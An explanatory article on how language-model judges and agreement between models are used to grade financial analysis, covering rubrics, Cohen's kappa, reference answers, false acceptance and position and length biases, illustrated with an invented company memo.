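# Model judges and agreement between models as tests of financial analysis

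## What there is to grade in a piece of financial analysis

A model judge is a language model prompted to score, compare or check another model's output. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "LLM-as-a-judge" for this practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to grade chat assistants because human grading was slow and costly.

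Language models now write equity research and other long financial reports, which combine facts, calculations and judgements from several sources into a conclusion. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), experts grading such reports at JPMorganChase each spent tens of hours on a single report. Researchers therefore hand much of the grading to model judges, and some treat agreement among several models as a further sign of quality. How reliable a score or an agreement is depends on which part of the analysis it concerns.

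An invented company will serve as the running example. Its annual filing shows revenue of 460 million, up from 400 million the year before, and an operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) of 10%, down from 12%. A language model reads the filing and writes this memo:

> Revenue grew 15% to 460 million. Operating margin slipped from 12% to 10%, but operating profit rose. The pressure on margins is temporary. We expect the shares to outperform.

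Operating profit fell from 48 million (12% of 400 million) to 46 million (10% of 460 million). The memo also leaves out a note in the filing that one non-recurring contract supplied 40 million of the 60 million in new revenue. Without that contract, revenue would have grown 5%.

### Five components, and what "correct" means for each

| Component | In the memo | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Revenue was 460 million | The filing |
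| Calculation | Operating profit rose | Arithmetic on the filing's figures |
| Omission | The 40 million contract is missing | An expert view of what matters to the reader |
| Interpretive judgement | The margin pressure is temporary | Whether evidence and reasoning support it |
| Forecast | The shares will outperform | What the shares later do |

Facts are the simplest thing to grade, provided the checker has the right document and the right period. Haque and colleagues had one model extract the claims in each report and another compare them with the pages that the report cited. The cited pages supported 86.0% of claims in reports that OpenAI's research agent wrote in one of two house styles, and 53.2% of claims in reports by xAI's Grok. A claim can pass this test and still be false if the cited page is wrong.

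Calculations also have right answers, but sometimes more than one. Operating profit before restructuring charges differs from operating profit after them, and an analyst may use either. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each accepted convention its own expected value, so that an answer can use either convention but cannot mix the two. A difference in convention does not explain the memo's error, because the memo uses the same margin as the filing. A right answer can also come from the wrong data. *FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on Chinese market data, therefore marks the answer and, separately, whether the model retrieved the correct fields and dates.

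Omissions are harder to grade because a missing fact leaves no sentence to check. Standard V(B) of the CFA Institute, which certifies investment analysts, requires members to use "reasonable judgment in identifying which factors are important" and to tell clients about those factors. But applying the standard means deciding what is material, and *FinAutoRubric* (Lee et al.) points out that financial institutions define materiality differently.

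A report can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead by what it leaves out. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) took 300 sections of quarterly filings in which the managers of large American companies discuss their results. One model summarised each section, and two other models then gave a bullish, neutral or bearish view, once from the original and once from the summary. The view changed in 31.5% of cases when the models read a plain summary, compared with 7.0% when they reread the original. Caveats, comparisons and offsetting signals made up 25% of the facts in the originals and 9% in the summaries. Restoring the dropped context reversed 37% of the changes, compared with 16–19% for adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts. The readers in this experiment were models rather than investors, and the original view was not necessarily right.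 But the result shows that checking the accuracy of each sentence is too weak a test.

Judges also seem to be worse at detecting omissions than other errors. The cleanest evidence comes from clinical notes rather than finance. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) paired each flawed note with a version without the flaw and tested eight judge designs. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79–94% of pairs when it contained an added or altered fact, but in only 50–63% when a fact was missing, where chance would give 50%.

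One way to grade omissions fairly is to list in advance what a careful reader could have found. In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026), a model with research tools listed, for each merger, non-obvious risks and other facts that could be found within about a week of the announcement. A grader then marked each one as fully, partially or not covered. The cut-off date keeps out hindsight, so the memo should be marked down for omitting the contract, which was already in the filing, but not for omitting a customer's bankruptcy six months later. The weakness is that a model also wrote the list, so its selection of what matters replaces an expert's.

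The claim that the margin pressure is temporary is an interpretive judgement. Two competent analysts could read the same filing and disagree about it, so "correct" can only mean defensible, meaning consistent with the facts, supported by evidence, and honest about the evidence against it. The memo gives no reason for the claim, so it fails even this lenient standard. The missing contract is a further problem because it bears directly on whether the pressure is temporary. If the contract earned a low margin, the pressure may end when the contract does, but if it earned a high one, the rest of the business is doing worse than the 10% suggests.

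*FinAutoRubric* builds this difference into its marking. Where sourced facts or a reproducible calculation settle a point, the judge checks for one expected value. Where more than one conclusion could be well supported, it accepts any of them. All six systems tested scored highest on the judgement criteria. The leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 86.5% on those, 70.3% on quantitative criteria and 68.6% on factual ones. These scores don't establish that the models interpret better than they calculate, because the judgement criteria accept a wider range of answers and the averages cover different sets of questions. *FinAutoRubric* also notes that the scores come from judges and that experts have not verified the answers' correctness.

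A forecast can be checked against what happened, but only later and only if it was specific enough. The memo's "outperform" needs a benchmark and a horizon, and the memo gives neither. Haque and colleagues counted a target price at least 10% above the current price as a buy and one at least 10% below as a sell. They then checked these calls against prices three and six months later, using two measures. Directional accuracy is the proportion of buy and sell calls for which the price moved the right way. Signed recommendation loss compares the share's return with that of the S&P 500 index, the kind of comparison "outperform" implies, and penalises wrong calls by the size of the gap. If a share gains 5% while the index gains 8%, a buy call is right on the first measure and wrong on the second.

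The horizon over which calls are graded matters as much. At three months, one firm's professional analysts were right 64.5% of the time and OpenAI's agent 63.3%. At six months, the analysts were right 53.3% of the time and the agent 76.9%. The sample had only 25 companies, so neither ordering is much evidence of who makes better calls.

A good outcome also doesn't show that the analysis behind it was sound. The example company's shares could rise sharply on a takeover bid even though its operating profit had fallen. *Herculean* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, tracks the portfolio results of the agents' ratings but grades the supporting reports separately, for accuracy, fidelity to evidence and quality of reasoning.

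Only part of this is "subjective", though people often apply the word to all of it. Haque and colleagues describe qualities such as coherence and analytical depth as "largely" subjective and treat claim checks and forecast errors as objective, which seems about right. Whether profit rose is a matter of fact. A forecast is uncertain when the analyst makes it, but the later price is a fact. Deciding how much an omission matters takes judgement, although few would dispute the importance of a contract that supplied two-thirds of a company's growth. Interpretation is the most open to disagreement, but even there some reasoning is plainly bad. The CFA Institute's standard requires analysts to distinguish fact from opinion when they present their work. The memo states "operating profit rose" and "the pressure on margins is temporary" in the same tone, so a reader could easily take both as findings.

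### Forms of judging

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two reports and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging AI with AI*, a primer from the London Stock Exchange Group's analytics business, recommends this method for checking whether a new model improves on the old one. Comparisons are intuitive, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten reports to 4,950 for a hundred. The results are also only relative, so a report can win even if both wrongly say that operating profit rose.

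In single-answer grading, the judge gives one report a score. This scales better than comparing reports in pairs, but Zheng and colleagues warned that it may miss subtle differences between answers, and that scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. Each score also needs a clear meaning. Haque and colleagues chose four grades, from poor to excellent, because they expected both people and models to apply them more consistently than a ten-point scale.

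A rubric splits the score into a list of criteria, which the judge marks one by one, often as yes or no. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, had 182 finance and legal professionals write questions and rubrics for Scale AI, with 10 to 30 criteria per question. Each criterion covers a single point and carries a weight from −10 to +10, the negative weights being for things that a good answer should not contain. A rubric of this kind for the memo might read:

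- +9: gives the fall in operating profit from 48 to 46 million
- +8: discloses that one non-recurring contract supplied 40 million of the new revenue
- +5: offers evidence on whether the margin pressure will last
- +4: reports revenue growth of 15%
- −9: claims that operating profit rose

The memo earns 4 points, loses 9 and ends at −5 out of a possible 26, or zero if negative scores are not allowed. It would get full marks on a less demanding rubric that checked only whether it covers revenue and margins, comments on the outlook and takes a view on the shares. Both rubrics are easy to apply consistently, and they differ only in what their writers thought worth checking.

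Any of these forms can include a reference answer, a trusted answer for the judge to compare against. Zheng and colleagues listed reference-guided grading as a third variety of judging, but noted that users can combine the varieties. In a rubric, the reference may be part of the criterion. "Gives the fall in operating profit from 48 to 46 million" contains the answer, which the judge would have to work out if the criterion were "calculates the change in operating profit correctly". The order, length and style of the reports can sway the verdict in any of these forms.

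Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), who validate such systems at the consultancy Prometeia, advise financial institutions in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* to define correct, acceptable and incomplete behavior for each use before they pick any metric. The choice of form should also come after those definitions. The paper describes a model judge as "a structured evaluator, not a source of truth".

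### Four kinds of agreement

Reports on model judges often give an agreement figure, and the same word covers four different measurements.

**Judge with expert.** This measures how often a model judge and human specialists reach the same verdict on the same reports. Of the four, only this one uses a standard from outside the models. On 32 reports about eight companies, Haque and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the experts 80.0% of the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.8% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 31.2%. All three models are now old, but they had the same guidance and the same reports, so a result for one judge is weak evidence about another.

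To measure **agreement between judges**, a researcher has several models grade the same text and compares their verdicts. In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) put yes-or-no questions about financial reports to three models from three companies. The models were unanimous on 3,436 of 4,052 verdicts, or 85%. Three experienced analysts were also unanimous on 2,867 of those, and there the two groups gave the same answer 98.67% of the time. This is encouraging, but it excludes every item on which either group was split. The researchers then kept only the criteria on which the three models agreed for all ten reports on a question, which left 3,687 of 14,450. They also removed criteria that did not distinguish between the reports, and called the remaining 2,600 "gold". They state that "gold" means reproducible and informative, and does not prove that each item is correct.

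A researcher can compare **independent answers from several models**, each of which reads the filing and does its own analysis. The models don't grade anything, so this is cross-model agreement on answers, which is easy to mistake for agreement between judges. Suppose five models all calculate an operating profit of 46 million. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, and anyone with a calculator can confirm the figure. If all five also conclude that the margin pressure is temporary, they may have reached that view separately or repeated a hopeful sentence from the company's management. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Payzun and colleagues describe the same danger among judges as an "agreement illusion", in which judges with shared blind spots agree on a wrong answer. For example, a panel could unanimously approve the memo because no member noticed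 the missing contract.

**Run-to-run agreement** is how often a model gives the same answer or verdict when asked again. Luan and colleagues ran the same judging prompt three times and got identical verdicts on 90.99% of items. Verdicts on insight criteria flipped more often (10.04%) than those on instruction-following criteria (6.85%). In a study of summaries, Lee and colleagues found that models repeated their bullish, neutral or bearish view of the same document about 90% of the time. If a judge changes one verdict in eleven when the prompt stays the same, a small gap between two reports' scores may be noise.

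### Reliability and validity

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy will show 72 every time a 70-kilo person steps on it. The scale is reliable, because repeated measurements agree, but it is not valid, because it does not show the person's actual weight. Exposing the fault requires an object of known weight, since repeating the measurement or using a second scale with the same defect would give the same wrong reading.

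Such a scale can still show which of two people is heavier, and some uses of model judges depend on this. Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between their two judges' scores, even though one judge gave lower scores than the other. They use the scores mainly to rank and diagnose models, and do not present them as calibrated measures of quality. Ranking this way works only if the error is the same for everyone. A judge that gives extra credit for length is like a scale that adds two kilos only to tall people, which makes its rankings wrong too.

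Some judges have high reliability but poor validity. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of judges outside finance, found judges that had repeat reliability above 0.95 but were severely biased towards answers in a particular position. Zheng and colleagues had seen a milder version of this problem when they added worked examples to GPT-4's prompt. The examples raised how often it gave the same verdict after the two answers were swapped from 65.0% to 77.5%. Zheng and colleagues cautioned that high consistency may not imply high accuracy, and left the examples out of their main experiments.

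Papers use terms differently, which makes some claims easy to misread. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes validity, robustness to bias, independence of errors and auditability under reliability. Some reliability statistics do not describe the judge at all. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines KR-20, a measure of how far yes-or-no items rise and fall together, and gives a case where it is 0.52. This value does not show that the judge is mediocre, because the set of responses largely determines it and a scorer that made no errors would get the same value.

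### Cohen's kappa

Two raters who pass most reports will often agree even if neither reads them. Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for this.

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level of chance.

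Take two raters who each pass 80% of reports and who agree on 84%. By chance, both would pass a report 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = \frac{0.16}{0.32} = 0.50$$

The raters' 84% agreement is halfway between chance and perfect agreement, which gives a kappa of 0.5. If each had passed only 50% of reports, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 84% would have given a kappa of 0.68. If a judge that passes every report replaced one of the raters, it would agree with the other on 80% of reports, but its kappa would be zero because that is the agreement expected by chance.

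The correction can be large. *Reliability without Validity* reports that kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below raw agreement for all 21 judges on MT-Bench (Zheng and colleagues' set of general chat questions). Either measure can also hide where a judge fails. In LSEG's worked example, a judge and one expert rated the relevance of 100 chatbot answers on a three-point scale and agreed on 80. The judge found 27 of the 30 answers that the expert had marked irrelevant, but only 9 of the 17 that the expert had put in the middle category.

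Kappa also shows how consistently experts grade. In *PRBench*, two experts who marked the same answers had a kappa of 0.589 with each other, and the two best model judges reached about 0.60 with the experts. In *FinResearchBench II*, the average kappa was 0.622 between analysts and 0.694 between analysts and model judges. Clearer criteria can raise kappa. In the clinical study by Fox and colleagues, two models that graded how much each detail mattered had a kappa of 0.18 without a written rubric. Two models with a rubric reached 0.66, although one of the models and the set of details were also different.

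The financial figures show that, on those criteria, a model judge was about as close to an expert as another expert was. They don't prove that judges have matched or overtaken experts, because every kappa would be just as high if the analysts and the models had all passed the memo without opening the filing.

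## What a model judge can verify, with and without a reference answer

A model judge can draw on the text in its prompt and on what it learned in training. If neither contains the information needed to settle a financial question, the judge can rely on little besides how the response reads. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters, using questions and grades from finance professionals.

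### One judging call

One of their questions concerns a company that leases telephones for its sales staff for two years from 1 April 2023. The company pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 on 31 March 2024 and $9,000 on 31 March 2025. The question is how the lease affects the accounts for the year to 31 December 2023 under IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases.

The payments total $21,000 over two years, or $10,500 a year. Nine months of the lease fall in 2023, so the expense is $7,875. The company has paid $3,000 of this, so it records the remaining $4,875 as an accrued expense, meaning a cost incurred but not yet paid.

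Suppose a model answers that the expense is $3,000, because that is what the company paid in 2023. Without a reference answer, the judge's prompt contains the conversation so far, the model's answer, and instructions to act impartially, identify any mistakes, explain its analysis and finish with "correct" or "incorrect" in a fixed format that a program can read. The prompt doesn't give the accounting rule, so the judge has to recall that IFRS 16 allows a simplified treatment for low-value assets and that telephones qualify. It then has to spread the cost over the lease, instead of treating each year's payments as that year's expense, and get the arithmetic right. If it gets any of these wrong, it may accept $3,000.

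A reference answer puts all of this into the prompt. The instructions now state that the reference "is always correct" and tell the judge to begin by comparing the two answers, which here are $7,875 and $3,000. The judge still needs some skill, for instance to detect a correct total that rests on a wrong step, but it no longer needs knowledge of lease accounting.

A source document helps a judge less than a reference answer does, because the judge still has to do the analysis. The memo about the invented company wrongly states that operating profit rose. A judge with the company's filing can look up revenue and margins for both years, but to find that profit fell, it must think to multiply revenue by margin for each year and do so correctly. It must also spot the note about the non-recurring contract and realise that the memo should have mentioned it.

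### Judging a question that the judge cannot answer

Instructing a judge to identify mistakes works only if it can recognise them. A judge that hasn't learned the accrual rule has no specific grounds to reject a wrong answer that names the right standard, uses the right vocabulary and gives a reason for its figure. Language models usually write this way whether or not they are right. If the judge would also have answered $3,000, the problem is worse, because the wrong answer matches its own and the correct figure looks like the error.

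A model judge may be least able to check the answers that most need checking. GPT-4o, the strongest model Krumdick and colleagues tested, answered 68.1% of their finance questions correctly. Suppose it judges 100 answers from another model that also gets 68 right, and it spots a wrong answer only when it could have answered the question itself. If the other model's 32 errors fell at random, about 10 would be on questions the judge can't answer, and it would approve them. If both models struggle with the same hard questions, that number might be 24. The judge would then approve 68 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so about a quarter of its approvals would be mistakes, compared with one in eight in the random case. The 24 is invented, but some overlap is likely when the questions themselves are hard.

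### The experiment in *No Free Labels*

Nine salaried analysts at a financial services company wrote the finance questions, which comprise 80 two-part conversations, or 160 questions, with full reference answers. Each question and answer took about an hour to write, clean and verify. Krumdick and colleagues call the set BFF-Bench, for Business and Finance Fundamentals. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, with corrected reference answers.

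Six models each answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 answers. Three people graded each answer as correct, incorrect or "not sure", using the reference answer. If any part of an answer was wrong, the whole answer counted as incorrect. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no consensus or agreed that they were unsure.

Five of the six models then served as judges; the smallest could not keep to the verdict format. Each judge graded every answer five times, and the majority verdict counted. The judges worked under three main conditions: with no reference, with a reference the judge had written itself, and with the human-written reference. Because the judges had also answered the questions, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge had got right from those it had got wrong.

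The table gives Cohen's kappa between judge and experts when the judge graded one answer at a time.

| Judge | Judge had answered correctly: no reference | Own reference | Human reference | Judge had answered wrongly: no reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
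| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

On questions that a judge had answered wrongly, its unaided verdicts were little better than chance. The human reference raised kappa on those questions to between 0.56 and 0.81. It would not have helped so much if the unaided verdicts were poor only because those questions were harder to grade.

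Pairwise comparison showed the same pattern. Each pair held one correct and one incorrect answer, and the judge saw it in both orders. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, its kappa as a judge was 0.78 with no reference, 0.86 with its own answer as the reference and 0.92 with the human reference. On questions it had answered incorrectly, its kappa was 0.30, 0.16 and 0.83, respectively. Phi 4's kappa on the questions it had answered incorrectly was −0.08, slightly worse than chance, both with no reference and with its own answer as the reference.

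A common piece of advice is to have the judge solve the problem first. This can help a judge that is able to solve the problem, but otherwise it gives the judge a wrong answer to compare against. A correct reference helped more than a stronger model did. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, reached an overall kappa of 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 without any.

Oddly, when GPT-4o had the human reference, its agreement with the experts in the table was higher on questions it had failed (0.81) than on those it had got right (0.59). This is probably because kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers in each group. On F1, another score with a maximum of 1, the two groups were almost level at 0.84 and 0.86. Without a reference, F1 was 0.34 for the questions GPT-4o had failed and 0.83 for the others, so the main finding doesn't depend on the choice of measure.

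The results don't separate the finance questions from the MT-Bench ones, although finance supplied 808 of the 1,036 answers in single grading. Some groups were small, and GPT-4o's 0.16 has a margin of error of 0.14. All five judges date from 2024. Current models would answer many more of the 160 questions, which should make them better unaided judges on this set. But they may be no better at judging answers to questions they still can't answer, and those questions are likely to be common in difficult analysis.

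The human graders also had the reference answers, and their guidelines required them to treat those answers as correct. When a judge received the same reference answers, some of the rise in agreement must have come from the judge and the graders using the same answers. If a reference answer were wrong, the judge and the human expert could agree and both be wrong.

### How good the reference has to be

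Krumdick and colleagues also tested what makes a reference useful. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, they gave all five judges different kinds of reference and measured agreement with the experts:

- a human-written reference gave a kappa of 0.69
- GPT-4o's own answer, which the experts had marked correct, gave 0.61
- the reference for an unrelated question gave 0.50
- no reference gave 0.46
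- a human reference that someone had edited to make it wrong gave 0.21

The margins of error for the first two overlap. Whether the reference is correct seems to matter much more than whether a person wrote it. An expert would still have to check a model's answer, but that could take less work than writing one from scratch.

Judges did worse with a wrong reference than with none, mostly because they rejected correct answers. GPT-4o sometimes approved correct answers despite a wrong reference. In one case, the reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account, and GPT-4o identified the error and approved the correct answer. It could do this only because it had already learned the definitions.

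Wrong references are not rare. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 MT-Bench references, which GPT-4 had generated, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3. Expert checking reduces such errors but may not remove them all. One BFF-Bench reference gives $183,160,000 divided by $550,750,000 as 33.24%, but the result is 33.26%. The error is harmless because the reference also accepts 33%, but a judge that took the reference literally could mark 33.26% wrong.

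A reference also covers only what its author put in. The grading guidelines in *No Free Labels* allowed an answer to add information that was not obviously wrong judging by the reference. If an answer left something out, graders were to decide whether the missing part was crucial and, if they could not tell, to lean towards "correct" or mark the answer unsure. These rules are sensible for a question with one answer but much weaker for a long report, which may contain dozens of claims that no reference mentions. If the reference for the memo gave the right profit figures but omitted the contract, it would help a judge catch the error about profit but not the one about the contract.

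### How closely judges match finance professionals

Several finance benchmarks have compared their judges with people. Haque and colleagues did so for equity research reports. *SECQUE* (Ben Yoash, Brief and colleagues, 2025) and *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used questions about company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (Ding, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced CNFinBench, a Chinese benchmark whose tasks range from reading company reports to resisting requests for help with fraud.

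| Study | What the judges graded | What the judges had | Human graders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haque and colleagues | 32 reports on four qualities: comprehensiveness, coherence, assumptions and analytical depth | Definitions, grade descriptions and examples | Eight experts, at least two per report | Grades matched in 31.2–80.0% of pairs, depending on the judge |
| Ben Yoash and colleagues | 124 answers to 62 questions, as correct, partly correct or incorrect | An expert-written answer | Financial experts, working independently | Accuracy 75%; F1 for "correct" 0.85 |
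| Jiang and colleagues | Answers to 4,500 questions, with four possible labels | A reference answer or source text | Human evaluators | "Agreement scores" of 79.57–90.22 for single judges |
| Ding and colleagues | 10% of the items in 21 tasks | A rubric for each task, often tied to a reference answer | Three professionals with 5–10 years' experience | Cohen's kappa, 0.58–0.84 |

These results can't be ranked against each other. A 75% match on three labels, for answers chosen because they were hard to grade, may reflect better judging than a 90% match on easier answers. Kappa is also usually lower than raw agreement on the same verdicts.

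How well a judge appears to agree with experts can depend on the measure, even for the same reports. In the study by Haque and colleagues, GPT-5 matched the experts' grades far more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but the two judges' grades had similar correlations with the experts', at 0.67 for GPT-5 and 0.61 for Gemini. Gemini seems to have put the reports in roughly the right order while often giving them different grades from the experts. That might be good enough for choosing the best of several reports, but not for deciding whether a report meets a fixed standard. Claude Sonnet 4 did badly on both measures, with a correlation of 0.16.

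The best judge can also change with the task. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5 had the highest agreement with people on questions that compared companies (90.22) or followed one company over several years (90.07). On questions about a single passage, its agreement was the lowest of the three judges, at 79.57. A weighted combination of the judges reached 88.82 on single-passage questions and about 90.4 on the other two types. However, Jiang and colleagues chose the weights to maximise agreement with the human grades, so the gain might be smaller on new questions.

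*SECQUE* has a similar problem. Ben Yoash and colleagues at Microsoft ran a GPT-4o judge five times on each answer, with scores of 0, 1 or 2, and added up the results. They then chose the pass mark that best fitted the experts' grades on the same 124 answers, which probably overstates the judge's agreement with the experts. But they had picked the 62 questions because several automated judges scored them differently, which would tend to lower agreement. They therefore regard the result as a lower bound. That may be right for typical questions, but tuning the pass mark makes it less certain. The pass mark was 6 out of 10, and the five scores for an answer never differed by more than one point, so an answer with one 2 and four 1s counted as fully correct.

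The CNFinBench figures are the hardest to interpret. The paper's main text gives a mean kappa of 0.74 for agreement between experts and model judges, and its appendix gives a range of 0.64 to 0.84. But the table behind these figures has values as low as 0.58, its task averages have a mean of about 0.72, and its caption describes them as agreement among the three experts. If the caption is right, the figures measure how much the experts agreed with one another about the judges' verdicts, and the experts would count as agreeing even if they all thought a verdict was wrong. The figures are therefore weak evidence that the judges matched experts.

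### False acceptance

Agreement scores combine two kinds of error that have very different consequences. Rejecting a good analysis wastes an analyst's time, while approving a bad one, called false acceptance, may let the error reach a client.

In a study by Ben Yoash and colleagues, experts agreed with 90.5% of the GPT-4o judge's "fully correct" ratings, so about one approval in ten was a false acceptance, although some of those answers were partly correct. The judge rated as fully correct 80% of the answers that the experts considered fully correct. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.85.

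With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, F1 was almost the same at 0.83. One in five of Llama's approvals was wrong, but it kept its score up by approving more of the good answers (86%). Only 7% of GPT-4o-mini's approvals were wrong, but it missed more than half of the good answers. A bank that used a judge to screen research before publication might reasonably prefer GPT-4o-mini, even though its F1 of 0.62 was by far the lowest.

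The value of an approval also depends on how many of the answers are wrong. Suppose a judge approves 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, it approves 72 correct answers and 4 wrong ones, so about 5% of its approvals are false. If the questions are harder and only 30 answers are correct, the same judge approves 27 correct answers and 14 wrong ones, and the share of false approvals rises to 34%. The share measured on easy questions can therefore be far too low for difficult ones. The gap may be larger in practice, because the judge's own error rate is also likely to rise with difficulty.

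In *No Free Labels*, judges were more likely to approve wrong answers that they had written themselves than wrong answers from other models. The gap was largest when the judge had no reference or had written its own. Human references narrowed the gap and reduced both false approvals and false rejections overall. With the deliberately wrong references, judges approved few wrong answers but rejected many correct ones. A low rate of false approvals is therefore reassuring only if there is also evidence that the judge approves correct answers.

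### How far experts agree with each other

Experts also disagree, which limits how closely any judge can match all of them. The three graders in *No Free Labels* were unanimous on only 54% of answers, even though they had a reference answer and the questions were meant to be unambiguous. It calculates the judges' kappas from the 86% of answers on which the graders reached a consensus, so the kappas measure agreement on the clearer cases. In *SECQUE*, the experts gave most answers the same score, but their scores for four answers ranged from incorrect to correct.

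In *PRBench* and *FinResearchBench II*, model judges agreed with experts at least as closely as experts agreed with each other. This does not by itself show that the judges are as good as experts, or better.

This doesn't follow, as a simple example shows. Suppose that experts grade reports as pass or fail, and that each report has a usual verdict, which any one expert gives 90% of the time. If experts depart from it independently, two of them will agree on 82% of reports (both give the usual verdict on 81% and both depart from it on 1%). A judge that always gives the usual verdict will agree with each expert 90% of the time. That is 8 percentage points more than the experts agree with one another, because the judge is more consistent than they are. These percentages are the same whether or not the usual verdict is correct, so if experts usually overlook a certain kind of error, the judge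 can reach 90% agreement while overlooking it every time.

Matching experts is still useful evidence, especially for qualities such as analytical depth, where expert opinion is the best standard available. It is less useful when a filing or a calculation can settle the question. Experts make mistakes on such questions. When Jiang and colleagues had human experts answer the *Fin-RATE* questions, the experts were fully correct on 92.40% of those about a single passage, 85.88% of those that followed a company over time and 82.68% of those that compared companies. Of the 433 comparison answers that were not fully correct, 370 were partly correct, meaning they contained no factual error but left out key information.

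## How order, length and style sway a model judge

A model judge may have the knowledge to check a report and still reach a wrong verdict because of how the report looks. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a judgement error, in which the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to spot a mistake, from a bias, in which something irrelevant shifts the verdict while the quality of the text stays the same. A researcher therefore tests for a bias by changing one irrelevant feature, running the judge again and checking whether the verdict changes.

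Zheng and colleagues started the list of biases in model judges in 2023 with the order of answers, their length and a judge's preference for its own answers. Later researchers added other biases, including those toward formatting, citations and confident wording. Nearly all the tests use general questions rather than financial reports, so they are better evidence that an effect exists than of its size in finance.

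### One change at a time

Suppose a judge compares the memo about the invented company with a plainly written alternative that reports the fall in operating profit and discloses the non-recurring contract. Each of these biases could lead the judge to prefer the wrong memo, or to pass it when grading it alone.

| Bias | Test that reveals it | How it could lift the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Swap the two texts and ask again | The judge leans towards the first text, and the memo comes first |
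| Length | Pad one text without adding content | The memo repeats the 15% revenue growth in three different ways and looks more thorough |
| Citation | Add references that support nothing | "Operating profit rose" gains a reference to an unrelated note in the filing |
| Confidence | Reword a claim more firmly | "Operating profit rose" becomes "operating profit undoubtedly rose" |
| Format | Put the same content under headings and bullet points | "Key takeaways" in bold make the memo look like professional research |
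| Leniency | Compare wrong approvals with wrong rejections | The judge finds the revenue and margins correct and passes the whole memo |

The design of a test can hide a judge's bias or exaggerate it. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, point out that a judge that dislikes padding will look reliable if the researcher pads only the worse answer. The bias can cause a wrong verdict only when the better answer is padded, so they test both cases. They also subtract the verdicts that change when the judge sees the same prompt again, which would otherwise exaggerate the bias.

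That subtraction matters for strong judges. Zhou and colleagues started with pairs of answers for which the human preference was known. To test biases of style, they used a model to remove the stylistic feature from the preferred answer and add it to the other. Across all 12 biases they tested, 10.2% of the correct verdicts of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, became wrong, compared with 35.2% for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. But some wrong verdicts also became correct. Claude lost 384 correct verdicts and gained 291, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 lost 1,087 and gained 118, and its accuracy fell by more than 21 points.

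### Order

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of similar answers. They then showed each pair to three model judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Anthropic's Claude v1 for 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard, because even people could not always tell the answers apart.

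*Reliability without Validity* (June 2026) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. It used three benchmarks:

- MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons of chat answers by human experts
- JudgeBench, with 350 harder items where one answer is objectively correct
- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer

To measure position bias, the researchers showed the judges each MT-Bench pair in both orders and counted how often the first answer won. An unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time, so position bias is how far that share is from 0.5. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, which means that one of the two positions won about 69% of the time with Qwen.

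A judge can also change its verdicts when the order is swapped, even if it doesn't favour either position. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had a position bias of only 0.004, but 9.5% of its MT-Bench verdicts changed after a swap. Some of those changes are probably noise, since its verdicts also varied a little when the order stayed the same.

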